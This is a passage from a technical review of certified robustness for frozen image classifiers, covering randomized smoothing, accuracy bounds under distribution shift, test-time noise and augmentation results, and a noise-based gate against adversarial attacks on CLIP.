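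Those results come from a classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained on images with Gaussian noise, at the same σ they later used for the vote, so the figures do not describe a frozen model with noise added at inference. They trained it this way because a network trained only on clean images may not recognise noisy ones. The theorem still holds for such a network, but the procedure will abstain if the votes are scattered across labels, and will certify a wrong label if the votes concentrate on it.

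*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares classifiers trained with and without noise on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For changes whose absolute values add up to at most 0.5, three methods based on Laplace or uniform noise reached certified accuracies of 56% to 70% with the classifiers trained on noisy images and 10% to 13% with the others. Random guessing would give 10%.

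Carlini and colleagues avoided the special training by putting a denoiser in front of an off-the-shelf classifier. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, used that method as a baseline, with 10,000 noisy runs per image. They also tested their own method, in which a separate smoothed model picks σ for each image. The theorem still holds if the chosen σ stays the same throughout the certified region, so the final radius is the smaller of the radius within which σ is stable and the radius within which the label is stable.

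| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noise, σ = 0.5 (Cohen and colleagues) | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% |
| Classifier trained on noise, σ = 1.0 (Cohen and colleagues) | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% |
| Denoiser and off-the-shelf classifier, σ = 0.5 (Sun and colleagues) | 74% | 64% | 52% | 0% |
| Denoiser and off-the-shelf classifier, σ = 1.0 (Sun and colleagues) | 56% | 48% | 37% | 24% |
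| σ chosen per image, fine-tuned classifier (Sun and colleagues) | 74% | 61% | 48% | 17% |

The zeros at a radius of 2.0 follow from the limits above, because with σ = 0.5 no radius can exceed 1.6 after 10,000 runs or 1.9 after 100,000. Choosing σ per image gives some protection at every radius, but on ImageNet a fixed σ of 0.5 does better up to a radius of 1.0. Larger models also contributed a good deal to the gains since 2019. Sun and colleagues used a classifier with 305 million parameters and a denoiser with 552 million.

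Other recent advances require a new model. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a network to handle the noise and classify in a single step. It beat the denoiser-based methods on ImageNet by 5.3% on average, with about 1/85 of the computation. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use no noise. They build networks whose output provably cannot change faster than the input, so a single run on the clean input gives a certificate with no chance of error. Their largest network (2 billion parameters) reached 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0, well below the best denoiser-based result of 52%.

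### What a radius covers

A certified radius applies to every change shorter than R, whether an attacker, a new camera or dust on the lens caused it. If distribution shift has moved an input by less than R, the smoothed model gives the shifted input the same label it would have given the original. That label can still be wrong. For example, the toy classifier's wrong label at 1.3 has a certified radius of 0.30, which is the distance back to the boundary at 1.

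The other question is how far real shifts move an input. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1.0, measured with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, can alter one value by 255 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, 100 values by 25 or 1,000 values by 8. Attackers can do a lot with a change of this length because they choose which values to alter. A change in lighting affects every value, so it can exceed this length even if each value changes only slightly.

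If each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image rises by the same amount c, the image moves by an L2 distance of c · √150,528, or about 388c. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers a uniform brightness change of at most 0.5/388 = 0.0013, or 0.33/255. Ordinary image files store each value in steps of 1/255, so the smallest uniform change possible in such a file moves the image by 1.52, about three times the radius.

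Brightening the image by 10% of the full range moves it by about 39, or 78 times the radius. Certifying a radius of 39 with 100,000 unanimous runs would require a σ of about 10, ten times the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise anything under that much noise.

The label may still stay the same when the image is brightened. The certificate has to hold in every direction, including the ones an attacker would pick, and the classifier may be very stable in the one direction that brightening moves the image. A user can test a particular shift on labelled examples, but the certificate does not help with that test. Proving something about accuracy over a whole shifted distribution takes a different argument, and text needs a different notion of distance.

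### Limits in high dimensions

The brightness figures reflect a general limit. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved that it applies to noise of any shape, even if the noise varies from input to input. They measure a change by its ℓp length, (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). With p = 2 this is the usual distance, and as p grows towards infinity it becomes the largest change to any single value, written ℓ∞. The largest radius that smoothing can usefully certify is at most of the order of

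min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2))

where d is the number of input values. For ℓ2 the ceiling does not grow with d, and for ℓ∞ it shrinks as 1/√d. Going from a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels to one of 224 by 224 lowers the ℓ∞ ceiling by a factor of seven.

Here "usefully" means that for any two inputs at least one unit apart, some classifier can still tell them apart after smoothing. Yang and colleagues impose this mild requirement because extremely wide noise would certify enormous radii but make the smoothed model return the same label for every input. The ceiling follows from this requirement together with the robustness requirement. The proof treats smoothing as a map from each input to the distribution of its noisy copies and uses a classical result on how much such a map must distort distances.

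Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, found the same rate of decline for p above 2 with a large class of noise distributions. They also showed that ordinary Gaussian noise is the best choice, up to a constant factor, among a family of generalised Gaussians. Switching to another of these distributions therefore doesn't avoid the limit.

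One reply is that larger images tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging each block of two by two pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so an image with twice the height and width can tolerate twice the σ and gets twice the ℓ2 radius. But the larger image also has four times as many values, which doubles the ℓ2 norm of a uniform change in brightness, so the certified change in brightness stays the same. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in practice, ℓ2 radii have not grown on datasets with larger images.

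The more promising replies drop the proof's assumption that the user knows only how often the model returns the right label under noise. Yang and colleagues mention an existing algorithm that uses many more statistics of the model's behaviour, but it is 100 times slower. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gets larger radii by adding a bound on how fast the model's output can change near the input, but this bound is hard to obtain for a model behind an API.

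The method of Li and colleagues requires only more noisy runs of the model. It counts the votes under a second noise distribution, typically one that leaves out the longest noise vectors, and computes the largest radius that the two counts together guarantee. If f gives the right label on essentially every noisy copy below a certain noise length, the method certifies a radius of at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d, and this bound grows with dimension. Their measurements suggest that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may meet this condition for a significant portion of inputs. A model that was never trained on noise seems less likely to meet it.

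For a 224 by 224 colour image, 0.02σ√d is 7.8σ, about twice the radius that the original theorem can certify from 100,000 unanimous runs. With σ = 0.5, the 7.8σ radius would be 3.9, a tenth of the distance that the 10% brightening moves the image.

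## Guarantees for accuracy on a shifted distribution

A certified radius protects one prediction from small changes to one input, but a hospital that has just installed a new scanner needs to know how many of next month's images the model will label correctly. *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound on how much accuracy can change. If inputs move by at most ε on average, the accuracy of a model that adds random noise to each input changes by at most ψ(ε), where the function ψ depends on the noise and not on the model.

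### The theorem

The theorem concerns a randomised model that adds noise to the input once, runs the frozen model on that noisy copy and returns the output, without voting or averaging over several copies. Its accuracy on a distribution is the probability that the output is correct, taken over both the random draw of the input and the noise.

The size of the shift is the Wasserstein distance between the original and shifted distributions. To picture it, pair every original input with a shifted input that has the same correct label, and choose the pairs so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. That average is the Wasserstein distance. For every shifted distribution within a distance ε of the original,

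|accuracy on the original distribution − accuracy on the shifted distribution| ≤ ψ(ε)

If the noise is Gaussian and distance is the ordinary ℓ2 distance between inputs, then

ψ(ε) = erf(ε/(2√2σ)) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1

where erf is the error function, another way of writing the area under a bell curve.

Suppose a frozen model is right on 80% of original inputs after noise with σ = 0.5 is added. If the shift moves inputs by 0.1 on average, ψ is 0.08, so the randomised model keeps an accuracy of at least 72%. If the average move is 0.5, ψ is 0.38 and the guarantee drops to about 42%. The guarantee is zero for average moves beyond 1.28. For a small average move ε, the guaranteed accuracy falls by roughly 0.4 · ε/σ, so doubling σ halves the drop, provided that the model stays accurate under the extra noise.

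The bound is two-sided, so accuracy on the shifted data in the first case also cannot exceed 88%. The theorem is therefore about stability, and it gives no reason to think that a model is more accurate on shifted data with noise than without it.

### Why it holds

The proof first compares one original input with its shifted partner. Adding noise to each input gives a distribution of noisy copies, and the two distributions overlap. The total variation (TV) distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If we pick one of the distributions by a fair coin flip and draw a noisy copy from it, the best possible guess of which one we picked is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. For two inputs 0.1 apart and σ = 0.5, the TV distance is 0.08, so the best guess is right only 54% of the time.

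Both inputs have the same correct label, so for any frozen model, the probability of labeling a noisy copy correctly can differ between the two noise distributions by at most their total variation distance. For Gaussian noise, that distance is exactly ψ(d), where d is the distance between the inputs.

The last step is to average over all the pairs. Kumar and colleagues use the fact that ψ is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly as d grows. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function's values is at most its value at the average input. The average change in accuracy is therefore at most ψ(average distance), which is at most ψ(ε).

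This last step makes the guarantee loose when a shift is uneven. Suppose nine images in ten stay as they were and the tenth moves by 5, for an average of 0.5. With σ = 0.5, the theorem bounds the loss in accuracy at 38 points, but the true loss cannot exceed 10 points because only a tenth of the images changed. A user who knows only the average shift can rely only on the 38-point bound. The theorem does still cover the images that moved by 5, which is farther than any realistic certified radius.

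The argument depends on the noise because, without it, the clouds shrink to two separate points that can be told apart perfectly, and an arbitrarily small shift could push every input across a decision boundary.

### One noisy run per input

Estimating average accuracy takes far fewer noisy runs than estimating the vote shares behind a certified radius. Each labelled input needs only one noisy run, because the errors that the noise causes on single inputs average out over the sample.

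1. Draw labelled inputs from the original distribution and run the frozen model once on a noisy copy of each.
2. Count the correct answers and compute a lower confidence bound on accuracy.
3. Subtract ψ(ε).

The guarantee requires no labeled data from the shifted distribution, and it holds for every shift within ε. Estimating accuracy from a modest sample loosens it somewhat. If the model gets 800 of 1,000 noisy inputs right, the lower bound on its accuracy at 99.9% confidence is about 76%, which lowers the guarantee for ε = 0.1 from 72% to about 68%. A customer of a paid API would pay for 1,000 calls to certify the whole distribution, and then for one call per prediction.

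Individual predictions are random, and the theorem does not limit how often the same photograph gets different labels. A majority vote over n noisy copies would steady the predictions and would often raise accuracy, but it weakens the guarantee. Two inputs are easier to tell apart from n noisy copies than from one, and for Gaussian noise the argument of ψ grows by a factor of √n. With n = 9, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the same proof allows accuracy to fall by 24 percentage points instead of 8, though the loss may be much smaller in practice.

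### Noise on colour and brightness instead of pixels

Like the certified radius, the theorem is weak against visible changes when the noise is added to pixels. Brightening a 32 by 32 colour image by a tenth of the full range moves it by about 5.5 in ℓ2 distance. At σ = 0.5, ψ(5.5) is practically 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

Kumar and colleagues avoid this by measuring the size of a shift by the few parameters of the transformation that produces it, and they add noise to those parameters. Their colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue channels by 2 raised to the powers θR, θG and θB, then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. With θ = (1, −1, 0), red doubles and green halves before the rescaling. The distance between the original and shifted images is the length of θ, √2 ≈ 1.41, however many pixels change.

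The randomised model draws three Gaussian numbers, uses them to recolour the image and runs the frozen model on the result. Colour shifts add up, so applying θ₁ and then θ₂ gives the same image as applying θ₁ + θ₂. Adding this noise to an image already recoloured by θ is therefore the same as adding noise centred at θ to the original. The two distributions to compare are three-dimensional Gaussians, and the formula for ψ still applies.

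The noise can be strong here because it leaves shapes and textures largely unchanged. With σ = 10, the red and green change lowers accuracy by at most 5.6 points. That σ is extreme, because the largest of the three exponents exceeds the next by about 8.5 on average, a factor of about 350. The frozen model therefore usually receives an image in which one colour channel is far stronger than the other two.

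The user can remove the dependence on ε entirely by picking one of the three channels at random, rescaling it so that its maximum is 1, and setting the others to zero. A colour shift only multiplies each channel by a constant, which the rescaling cancels. The frozen model therefore receives the same inputs before and after the shift, so ψ is zero and accuracy cannot change. The same holds for hue, which is an angle on the colour wheel. If the user rotates it by an angle drawn uniformly from the whole circle, any earlier rotation makes no difference.

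For brightness and saturation, Kumar and colleagues add uniform noise between 0 and a to two parameters, which gives ψ(ε) = min(ε/a, 1). Their proof that these shifts are additive covers only non-negative parameters, which raise the average saturation or brightness before the image is rescaled.

This kind of invariance comes from discarding information. A classifier that receives only one color channel cannot compare red with green. Losing that comparison does no harm when the task is telling ships from horses, but it makes the classifier unreliable at judging whether a tomato is ripe.

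### The experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 20-layer network on SVHN, adding noise of the relevant kind to the training images. Certifying a model with 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so the same images were presumably reused with fresh noise. If so, the confidence level strictly applies to the test set and not to all such photographs, a difference of about one percentage point of accuracy.

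On CIFAR-10, picking one channel at random gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size, and random hue rotation gave 87.9% for hue shifts of any size. Pixel noise could not come close to guaranteeing accuracy under such visible changes.

They also compared the certified accuracy with the measured accuracy of two models that received no noise at inference, one trained normally and one trained on noisy images. The shifted images were randomly recoloured or brightened. Although it is a worst-case bound, the certified accuracy was often higher than the normally trained model's accuracy. For small shifts it was reasonably close to the noise-trained model's accuracy, and for hue the two were nearly equal.

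The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise at inference, because the certified model had noise both in training and at inference, while the model it beat had neither. Noise at inference did make the guarantee provable, but noise in training may account for most of the gain in accuracy, since a model with noise only in training did about as well as the guarantee.

The appendices test pixel noise against an attacker with a limited average budget. For each image, this attacker finds the smallest change that fools the classifier. It then skips the images that need a change above some threshold and uses the budget on the rest. The certified accuracy stayed far above the accuracy measured for an undefended classifier under this attack. Cohen and colleagues had trained the certified CIFAR-10 models on Gaussian noise, so again the advantage does not come from inference-time noise alone.

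Another experiment applies the bound in the opposite direction, from altered images to ordinary ones. It uses "unlearnable" datasets, whose images have been altered slightly so that models trained on them fail on ordinary images. Since the theorem limits the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of image, a randomised model that does well on the altered ones must also do reasonably well on the ordinary ones. In an earlier version of the work, *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022), the two accuracies were similar, but the noise reduced both substantially.

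### What the theorem offers a frozen model

The theorem holds for any base model, including one that never saw noise in training. The guaranteed accuracy is the model's accuracy on noisy inputs minus ψ(ε). A frozen classifier that is right on 90% of clean images but only 30% of noisy ones at σ = 0.5 has a guarantee of 22% for ε = 0.1. Less noise may raise the guarantee. If accuracy is 80% at σ = 0.1, the guarantee is 42%, because ψ(ε) rises from 0.08 to 0.38, and this is still too low to justify relying on the model.

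Colour noise may reduce a frozen model's accuracy less than pixel noise does, especially if its training images already varied in colour. But in the experiments, certified accuracy roughly increased with the amount of noise in training, reaching at best 87.9% for random hue rotation and 87.1% for random channel selection. A model trained without such noise probably falls short of these figures. A user can estimate the gap for a particular model by running it once, with noise, on each of a few hundred labelled images.

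The user also has to know the type of shift in advance. If no colour parameters turn an old image into its new partner, the distance between them is infinite. The guarantee for colour shifts therefore doesn't cover a new scanner that changes colour and also sharpens edges, even if the sharpening is barely visible. Kumar and colleagues named weather patterns and facial expressions among the harder cases for future research. Such shifts have no short list of parameters that add when one shift follows another.

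Even for a known type of shift, the user must choose ε. The average distance between any set of matched pairs is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance for that sample, so a laboratory could scan the same slides on both machines and use the average distance as ε. But it could then also measure accuracy directly by running the model on the new scans, using the labels from the old ones. The guarantee is more useful before the new scanner arrives, when the laboratory can only estimate the size of the change.

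The theorem also requires correct labels to stay the same, so it assigns an infinite distance to any pair with different labels. This excludes concept shift and changes in how common each class is. If 5% of patients had a disease at the old hospital and 10% have it at the new one, any pairing must match some patients with partners who have a different diagnosis. A user can handle a change in class proportions by applying the bound to each class separately and weighting the results by the new proportions.

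### Later guarantees that use one noisy run

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) uses a single noisy run per input to make conformal prediction robust. Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate labels, and uses labelled calibration examples to choose a threshold so that the set contains the correct label, say, 90% of the time. This guarantee can fail badly when inputs change slightly. The method adds noise once to each calibration example and each new input, and calibrates to a stricter target. If no input moves by more than 0.25 and σ is 0.5, a target of 96.3% is enough to keep 90% coverage under the worst possible change.

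The sets were about as small as those of an earlier method that needs 70 to 110 runs per input. The method works with any black-box model. If a frozen model handles noise poorly, the sets get larger but the guarantee still holds. The user has to draw fresh noise each time, since an attacker who knows the noise can defeat the guarantee.

Their proof also suggests a tighter accuracy bound for shifts that move every input by at most r, not just inputs on average. As in the proof of the certified radius, if the probability of a correct answer on an input is p before the shift, it is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) afterwards. Zargarbashi and colleagues show that this expression is convex in p, so by Jensen's inequality the average accuracy after the shift is at least the same expression with p replaced by the average accuracy before the shift. The table gives both guarantees for σ = 0.5.

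| Size of move | 80% under noise, average move limited | 80% under noise, every move limited | 95% under noise, average move limited | 95% under noise, every move limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.0% | 73.9% | 87.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.25 | 60.3% | 63.4% | 75.3% | 87.4% |
| 0.5 | 41.7% | 43.7% | 56.7% | 74.1% |
| 1.0 | 11.7% | 12.3% | 26.7% | 36.1% |

The stricter assumption helps most when the model is already very accurate under noise. Few frozen models are likely to be that accurate with pixel noise at this level.

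In November 2026, the same group returned to single predictions. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the compute-heavy certificate with a test that approves or rejects each prediction after one noisy run. The test is tuned on unlabelled examples so that, on average over future inputs, it has at most a 5% chance of approving a prediction that a small change has flipped. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, the test approved 56% of inputs using 51 runs per input, 50 of them to choose the label, while randomized smoothing certified 70% with 2,000 runs.

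Using the compute-heavy certificate only on the rejected inputs raised the share to 72%, with an average of 829 runs. The 5% is an average, so the user can't be certain about any particular input, and some kinds of input may do worse. An approved prediction can also be wrong, because the test checks only whether the label has changed.

### Guarantees without noise

Some accuracy bounds for black-box models do not need noise. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) bounds a model's worst-case error on distributions within a given Hellinger distance of the original, and the method scaled to a large classifier on ImageNet. Hellinger distance compares how much probability two distributions give to the same inputs. It suits shifts that make familiar inputs more or less common, such as a higher proportion of night-time photographs. Kumar and colleagues object that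 the distance reaches its maximum whenever the two distributions have no inputs in common. This can happen when a new camera changes every image slightly, but adding noise makes the distributions overlap again.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, widen prediction intervals to cover both small changes to many inputs and large changes to a few. When one image in ten is badly altered, this describes the uneven shift better than the average change does.

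Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, also uses the Wasserstein distance and the same averaging step as the noise theorem. Chu replaces ψ with the lowest concave curve that lies above the model's own growth in error, meaning the most its error can rise when an input moves a given distance. This can give finite bounds even when the error has no fixed maximum slope. For a neural network, the exact curve is usually too hard to compute, so Chu builds an upper limit layer by layer from the network's weights. API customers do not have the weights, but they do not need them if they add noise, because ψ limits the growth in error for every possible model.

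## Accuracy lost and regained in frozen image classifiers

The guarantees for single inputs and for whole distributions both depend on the model's accuracy on noisy inputs, which may be low for a frozen model. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, warn that injecting noise only at inference "ruins the accuracy of the algorithm". They give no measurement to support this, and in their experiments they add noise during training as well as at inference.

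Adding weak noise to a frozen classifier's inputs often changes accuracy by less than a percentage point, while strong noise can lower it by ten points or more. On images that an attacker has altered, strong noise can restore much of the lost accuracy, at least when the attacker did not expect the noise. For natural distribution shifts, most of the evidence comes from averaging predictions over copies of an image altered in ways other than adding noise.

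### What noise costs on ordinary images

Noise at inference lowers accuracy even in a network trained with it, and a frozen model does not get that training. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues' network scored 95.8% without noise in training or use. With Gaussian noise in both, it scored 95.4% at σ = 0.005 and 82.4% at σ = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, σ = 0.25 cut accuracy from 79.1% to 55.3%.

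Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured the effect of weak noise on CLIP, a frozen network that had learned to match images with text from 400 million image–text pairs. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. Xing and colleagues added uniform noise of at most 4/255 to each pixel value and ran CLIP once on each noisy image.

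| Test images | Clean run | One noisy run |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 81.2% |
| Textures (DTD) | 40.6% | 38.0% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 42.6% | 53.2% |
| Average of 16 datasets | 61.5% | 61.6% |

Weak noise lowered accuracy on 11 of the 16 datasets. The overall average doesn't show this because accuracy on the satellite images rose by more than ten points, while the other 15 datasets lost just over half a point on average. Satellite images look little like most photographs on the web, so their gain could be a case of noise helping under a natural shift. But microscope images of lymph nodes are at least as unusual, and accuracy there rose only from 52.0% to 52.7%, on a two-way choice where guessing gives about 50%.

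Stronger noise reduces accuracy more. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested a larger version of CLIP on eight datasets, most of them with closely related categories such as aircraft models, flowers and pet breeds. It scored 76.1% on clean images. Judging from the figures they report, its accuracy fell to about 65.5% with uniform noise of up to 48/255 (a standard deviation of about 0.11).

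Averaging did not recover the lost accuracy. When Malik and colleagues averaged CLIP's features over ten noisy copies, accuracy was 63.0% with the same uniform noise and 62.3% with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.12. These results are only roughly comparable to the single noisy run, which did not combine features. Still, if the loss came mainly from random variation between runs, averaging ten copies should have recovered a good part of it.

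### Averaging over altered medical images

*I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* shows the same pattern in more detail for flips, crops and colour changes. In it, Medeiros trained four models on each of three sets of medical images: slides of colorectal tissue, photographs of skin lesions and microscope images of blood cells. The models ranged from logistic regression with about 21,000 parameters to ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11 million. Medeiros then averaged each model's predictions over 50 altered copies of every test image. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with one run on the unaltered image.

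| Images | Logistic regression | Two-layer network | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue | −5.3 | −0.6 | −28.6 | −31.6 |
| Skin lesions | −0.5 | −0.1 | −2.4 | +1.6 |
| Blood cells | −7.7 | −8.8 | −14.8 | −10.0 |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases. Using a single altered copy lowered it even more, by up to 43 points for ResNet-18 on the tissue slides. Averaging fifty copies recovered about a quarter of that loss, so most of it was bias, an error that the copies share. Replacing the average with a majority vote, or weighting the copies by the model's confidence, made little difference.

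Medeiros attributes the loss mainly to batch normalisation. These layers rescale a network's internal signals using averages stored during training, which no longer fit when the inputs change. Some evidence supports this. After Medeiros recomputed the averages on altered blood-cell images, ResNet-18 lost only 1.3 points with ten copies plus the original, compared with 7.2 before. On the tissue slides, however, recomputing them made accuracy worse. Batch normalisation also can't explain why logistic regression and the two-layer network, which have no such layers, lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells. The more general explanation is that the models had trained on unaltered images and could not handle altered ones. Recomputing the averages also changes the model, so it can't be done while keeping the model frozen.

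The kind of alteration mattered more than how the outputs were combined. ResNet-18 scored 95.7% on the unaltered blood cell images. With 25 altered copies of each image, it scored 90.1% when Medeiros changed only brightness and contrast and added blur, 88.1% with flips, rotations and crops, and 85.4% with both sets of changes. Including the original image with a single altered copy cut the small convolutional network's accuracy loss on the tissue slides from 37.0 points to 8.6, but the benefit faded from about ten copies on because the altered copies dominated the average.

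These losses are probably larger than most users would see. The images were only 28 by 28 pixels, so a rotation of 15 degrees changes a large share of the pixel values, and many deployed models have been trained on flipped and cropped images. Medeiros did not test additive noise, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much accuracy a model would lose when noise is added to a full-sized photograph.

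### Averaging under natural shift

Researchers often measure robustness to shift with variants of ImageNet. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes four of them. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, ImageNet-R contains other non-photorealistic renditions, and ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs that are hard to classify. A fifth variant, ImageNet-C, contains ordinary test images altered with noise, blur, simulated weather and digital distortions.

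Zhang and colleagues also tested plain averaging in the 2021 paper that introduced MEMO. They made 64 copies of each image with AugMix, which blends several chains of simple image operations, and averaged the predicted probabilities. The table gives error rates first without averaging and then with it, so lower is better. The ImageNet-C figures are errors relative to those of an older reference network.

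| Frozen model | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.7 → 77.9 | 63.9 → 61.3 | 100.0 → 98.4 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix training | 53.6 → 55.2 | 53.2 → 51.0 | 96.1 → 93.5 |
| ResNet-50, MoEx and CutMix training | 74.8 → 75.7 | 64.5 → 62.7 | 91.9 → 89.5 |
| Small robust vision transformer | 49.4 → 53.0 | 52.3 → 49.0 | 73.9 → 68.9 |

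Averaging increased error on the synthetic corruptions for all four models and reduced it on both natural shifts. The gains on ImageNet-R were modest but consistent, between 1.8 and 3.3 points.

The gains on ImageNet-A are harder to interpret. According to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), the dataset contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, which explains the 100% error in the first row. A model that is wrong on every image cannot get worse, so any procedure that changes some of its answers will seem to help. This selection matters less for the vision transformer, which has a different architecture and still improved by five points.

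Results on synthetic shifts are uneven because the effect of averaging depends on the type and severity of corruption. Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller network on CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. At the mildest level, averaging lowered the error for all 15. At the most severe, it raised the error for low contrast and three kinds of blur (from 24.1% to 28.3% for defocus blur) but lowered it for fog, from 28.0% to 23.3%. A plausible reason for the increases is that altering each copy adds to the damage in the image, and a heavily blurred image has little detail left to lose.

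Taori and colleagues offer a way to tell whether such gains concern shift at all. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that accuracy on the standard test set predicts accuracy on shifted photographs very well. A method that makes a model better at everything will therefore also raise its accuracy on shifted data. They define a model's effective robustness as

ρ = (accuracy on shifted data) − β(accuracy on standard data)

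where β is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy achieve. Only a positive ρ means that the model copes with the shift better than expected.

Plain averaging on CIFAR-10 seems to have improved accuracy generally. It cut the error from 9.2% to 7.3% on the ordinary test set, from 18.4% to 14.8% on a newly collected test set, and from 22.5% to 19.9% on the corrupted images. These are reductions of about a fifth on the first two and about an eighth on the third, so the proportional benefit was no larger under shift, though averaging still helps a user who only wants fewer mistakes.

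None of these copies contained added noise, and direct tests of plain random noise on natural shifts are hard to find. Imam and colleagues tested frozen CLIP on the ImageNet variants, but they tuned the noise for each image and combined it with crops and flips. With a fixed text prompt, their method raised accuracy by 2.9 points on ordinary ImageNet, 2.8 on ImageNet-V2, 3.0 on ImageNet-R, 1.9 on ImageNet-Sketch and 14.0 on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A was the only shifted set whose gain exceeded that of ordinary ImageNet by more than 0.1 points. Imam and colleagues limited their noise to 1/255. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, random noise with a limit four times as high barely changed CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, so noise as such probably contributed little to the gains.

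Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes, including noise and adversarial inputs, often carries over little or not at all to natural shifts. Networks trained to resist small attacks did show effective robustness to one natural shift, the slight changes between neighbouring video frames. They were more accurate on those frames than their standard accuracy predicted, by an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points on two datasets. But among ResNet-50 models, those trained this way were on average less accurate on the frames than ordinary ones, by 8.5 and 0.7 points.

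### Strong noise against adversarial inputs

Noise has a much larger effect on adversarial inputs. Malik and colleagues attacked CLIP with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues in many small steps and keeps the total change to each pixel value within a limit. With 100 steps and a limit of 4/255, accuracy on the eight datasets fell from 76.1% to 0.01%. Adding uniform noise of up to 48/255 to every attacked image raised accuracy to 60.5%, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.12 raised it to 60.4%.

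Weak noise recovers very little of the accuracy lost to attacks. In Xing and colleagues' experiments, an attack limited to 1/255 cut CLIP's average accuracy on 16 datasets to 2.7%, and adding noise of size 4/255 raised it only to 3.9%. Against an attack of 4/255, the same noise left accuracy below 0.1%.

The toy classifier, which is wrong in a thin band between 0.4 and 0.5, shows how noise strength can matter. For an input at 0.45, noise with σ = 0.01 leaves practically every copy inside the band, so the vote is almost unanimously wrong. The vote becomes correct only when σ exceeds about 0.074, because more than half the copies then land outside the band. An attacked image may sit in a similar region, where weak noise would leave most copies misclassified.

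Noise restores accuracy without pushing the image back towards the original. An attack that changes every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 4/255 moves it about 6.1 in ℓ2 distance, while noise of up to 48/255 moves it only about 0.11 along that direction. If CLIP's output changed linearly with the attack pattern, the noise would average out and the attack would still succeed. The recovery suggests that the model's response to the pattern is a fine detail of the function it computes, of the kind that smoothing removes.

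### Feature drift and the gate

Adding strong noise to every image sacrifices accuracy on the clean ones, so Malik and colleagues looked for a way to tell the two apart. They measure feature drift, the distance between the model's features for an image and for a noisy copy of it:

τ(x) = ‖F(x) − F(x + ε)‖

Xing and colleagues had found that under weak noise, the features of attacked images drift less than those of clean images, and called this "false stability". Malik and colleagues reproduced the effect but found that it reverses under strong noise, where attacked images drift much further than clean ones. This would be expected if attacked images escape from a small region while clean images move within a large one. The reversal also appeared with Gaussian noise and with attacks of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and changes of colour and geometry also separated attacked from clean images. The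 reversal largely vanished in two versions of CLIP trained on attacked images, and noise did not improve those models' accuracy under attack.

They turned this into a gate that decides which images receive a defence:

1. Run the feature extractor on the image as received and on one copy with uniform noise of up to 24/255.
2. Compute the drift between the two sets of features.
3. If the drift is above 0.85, apply the defence and use its answer.
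4. Otherwise, return the answer from the clean run.

The gate requires one extra run per image and left 90.34% of clean images unchanged. It uses the model's features, so it won't work with an API that returns only labels.

The benefit depends on the defence behind the gate. With noise alone, the mean of clean and attacked accuracy rose only from 63.0% to 66.6%. A stronger defence averages the features of ten noisy copies and then moves the image's features past that average:

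new features = (1 − α) · F(x) + α · (average of F over noisy copies)

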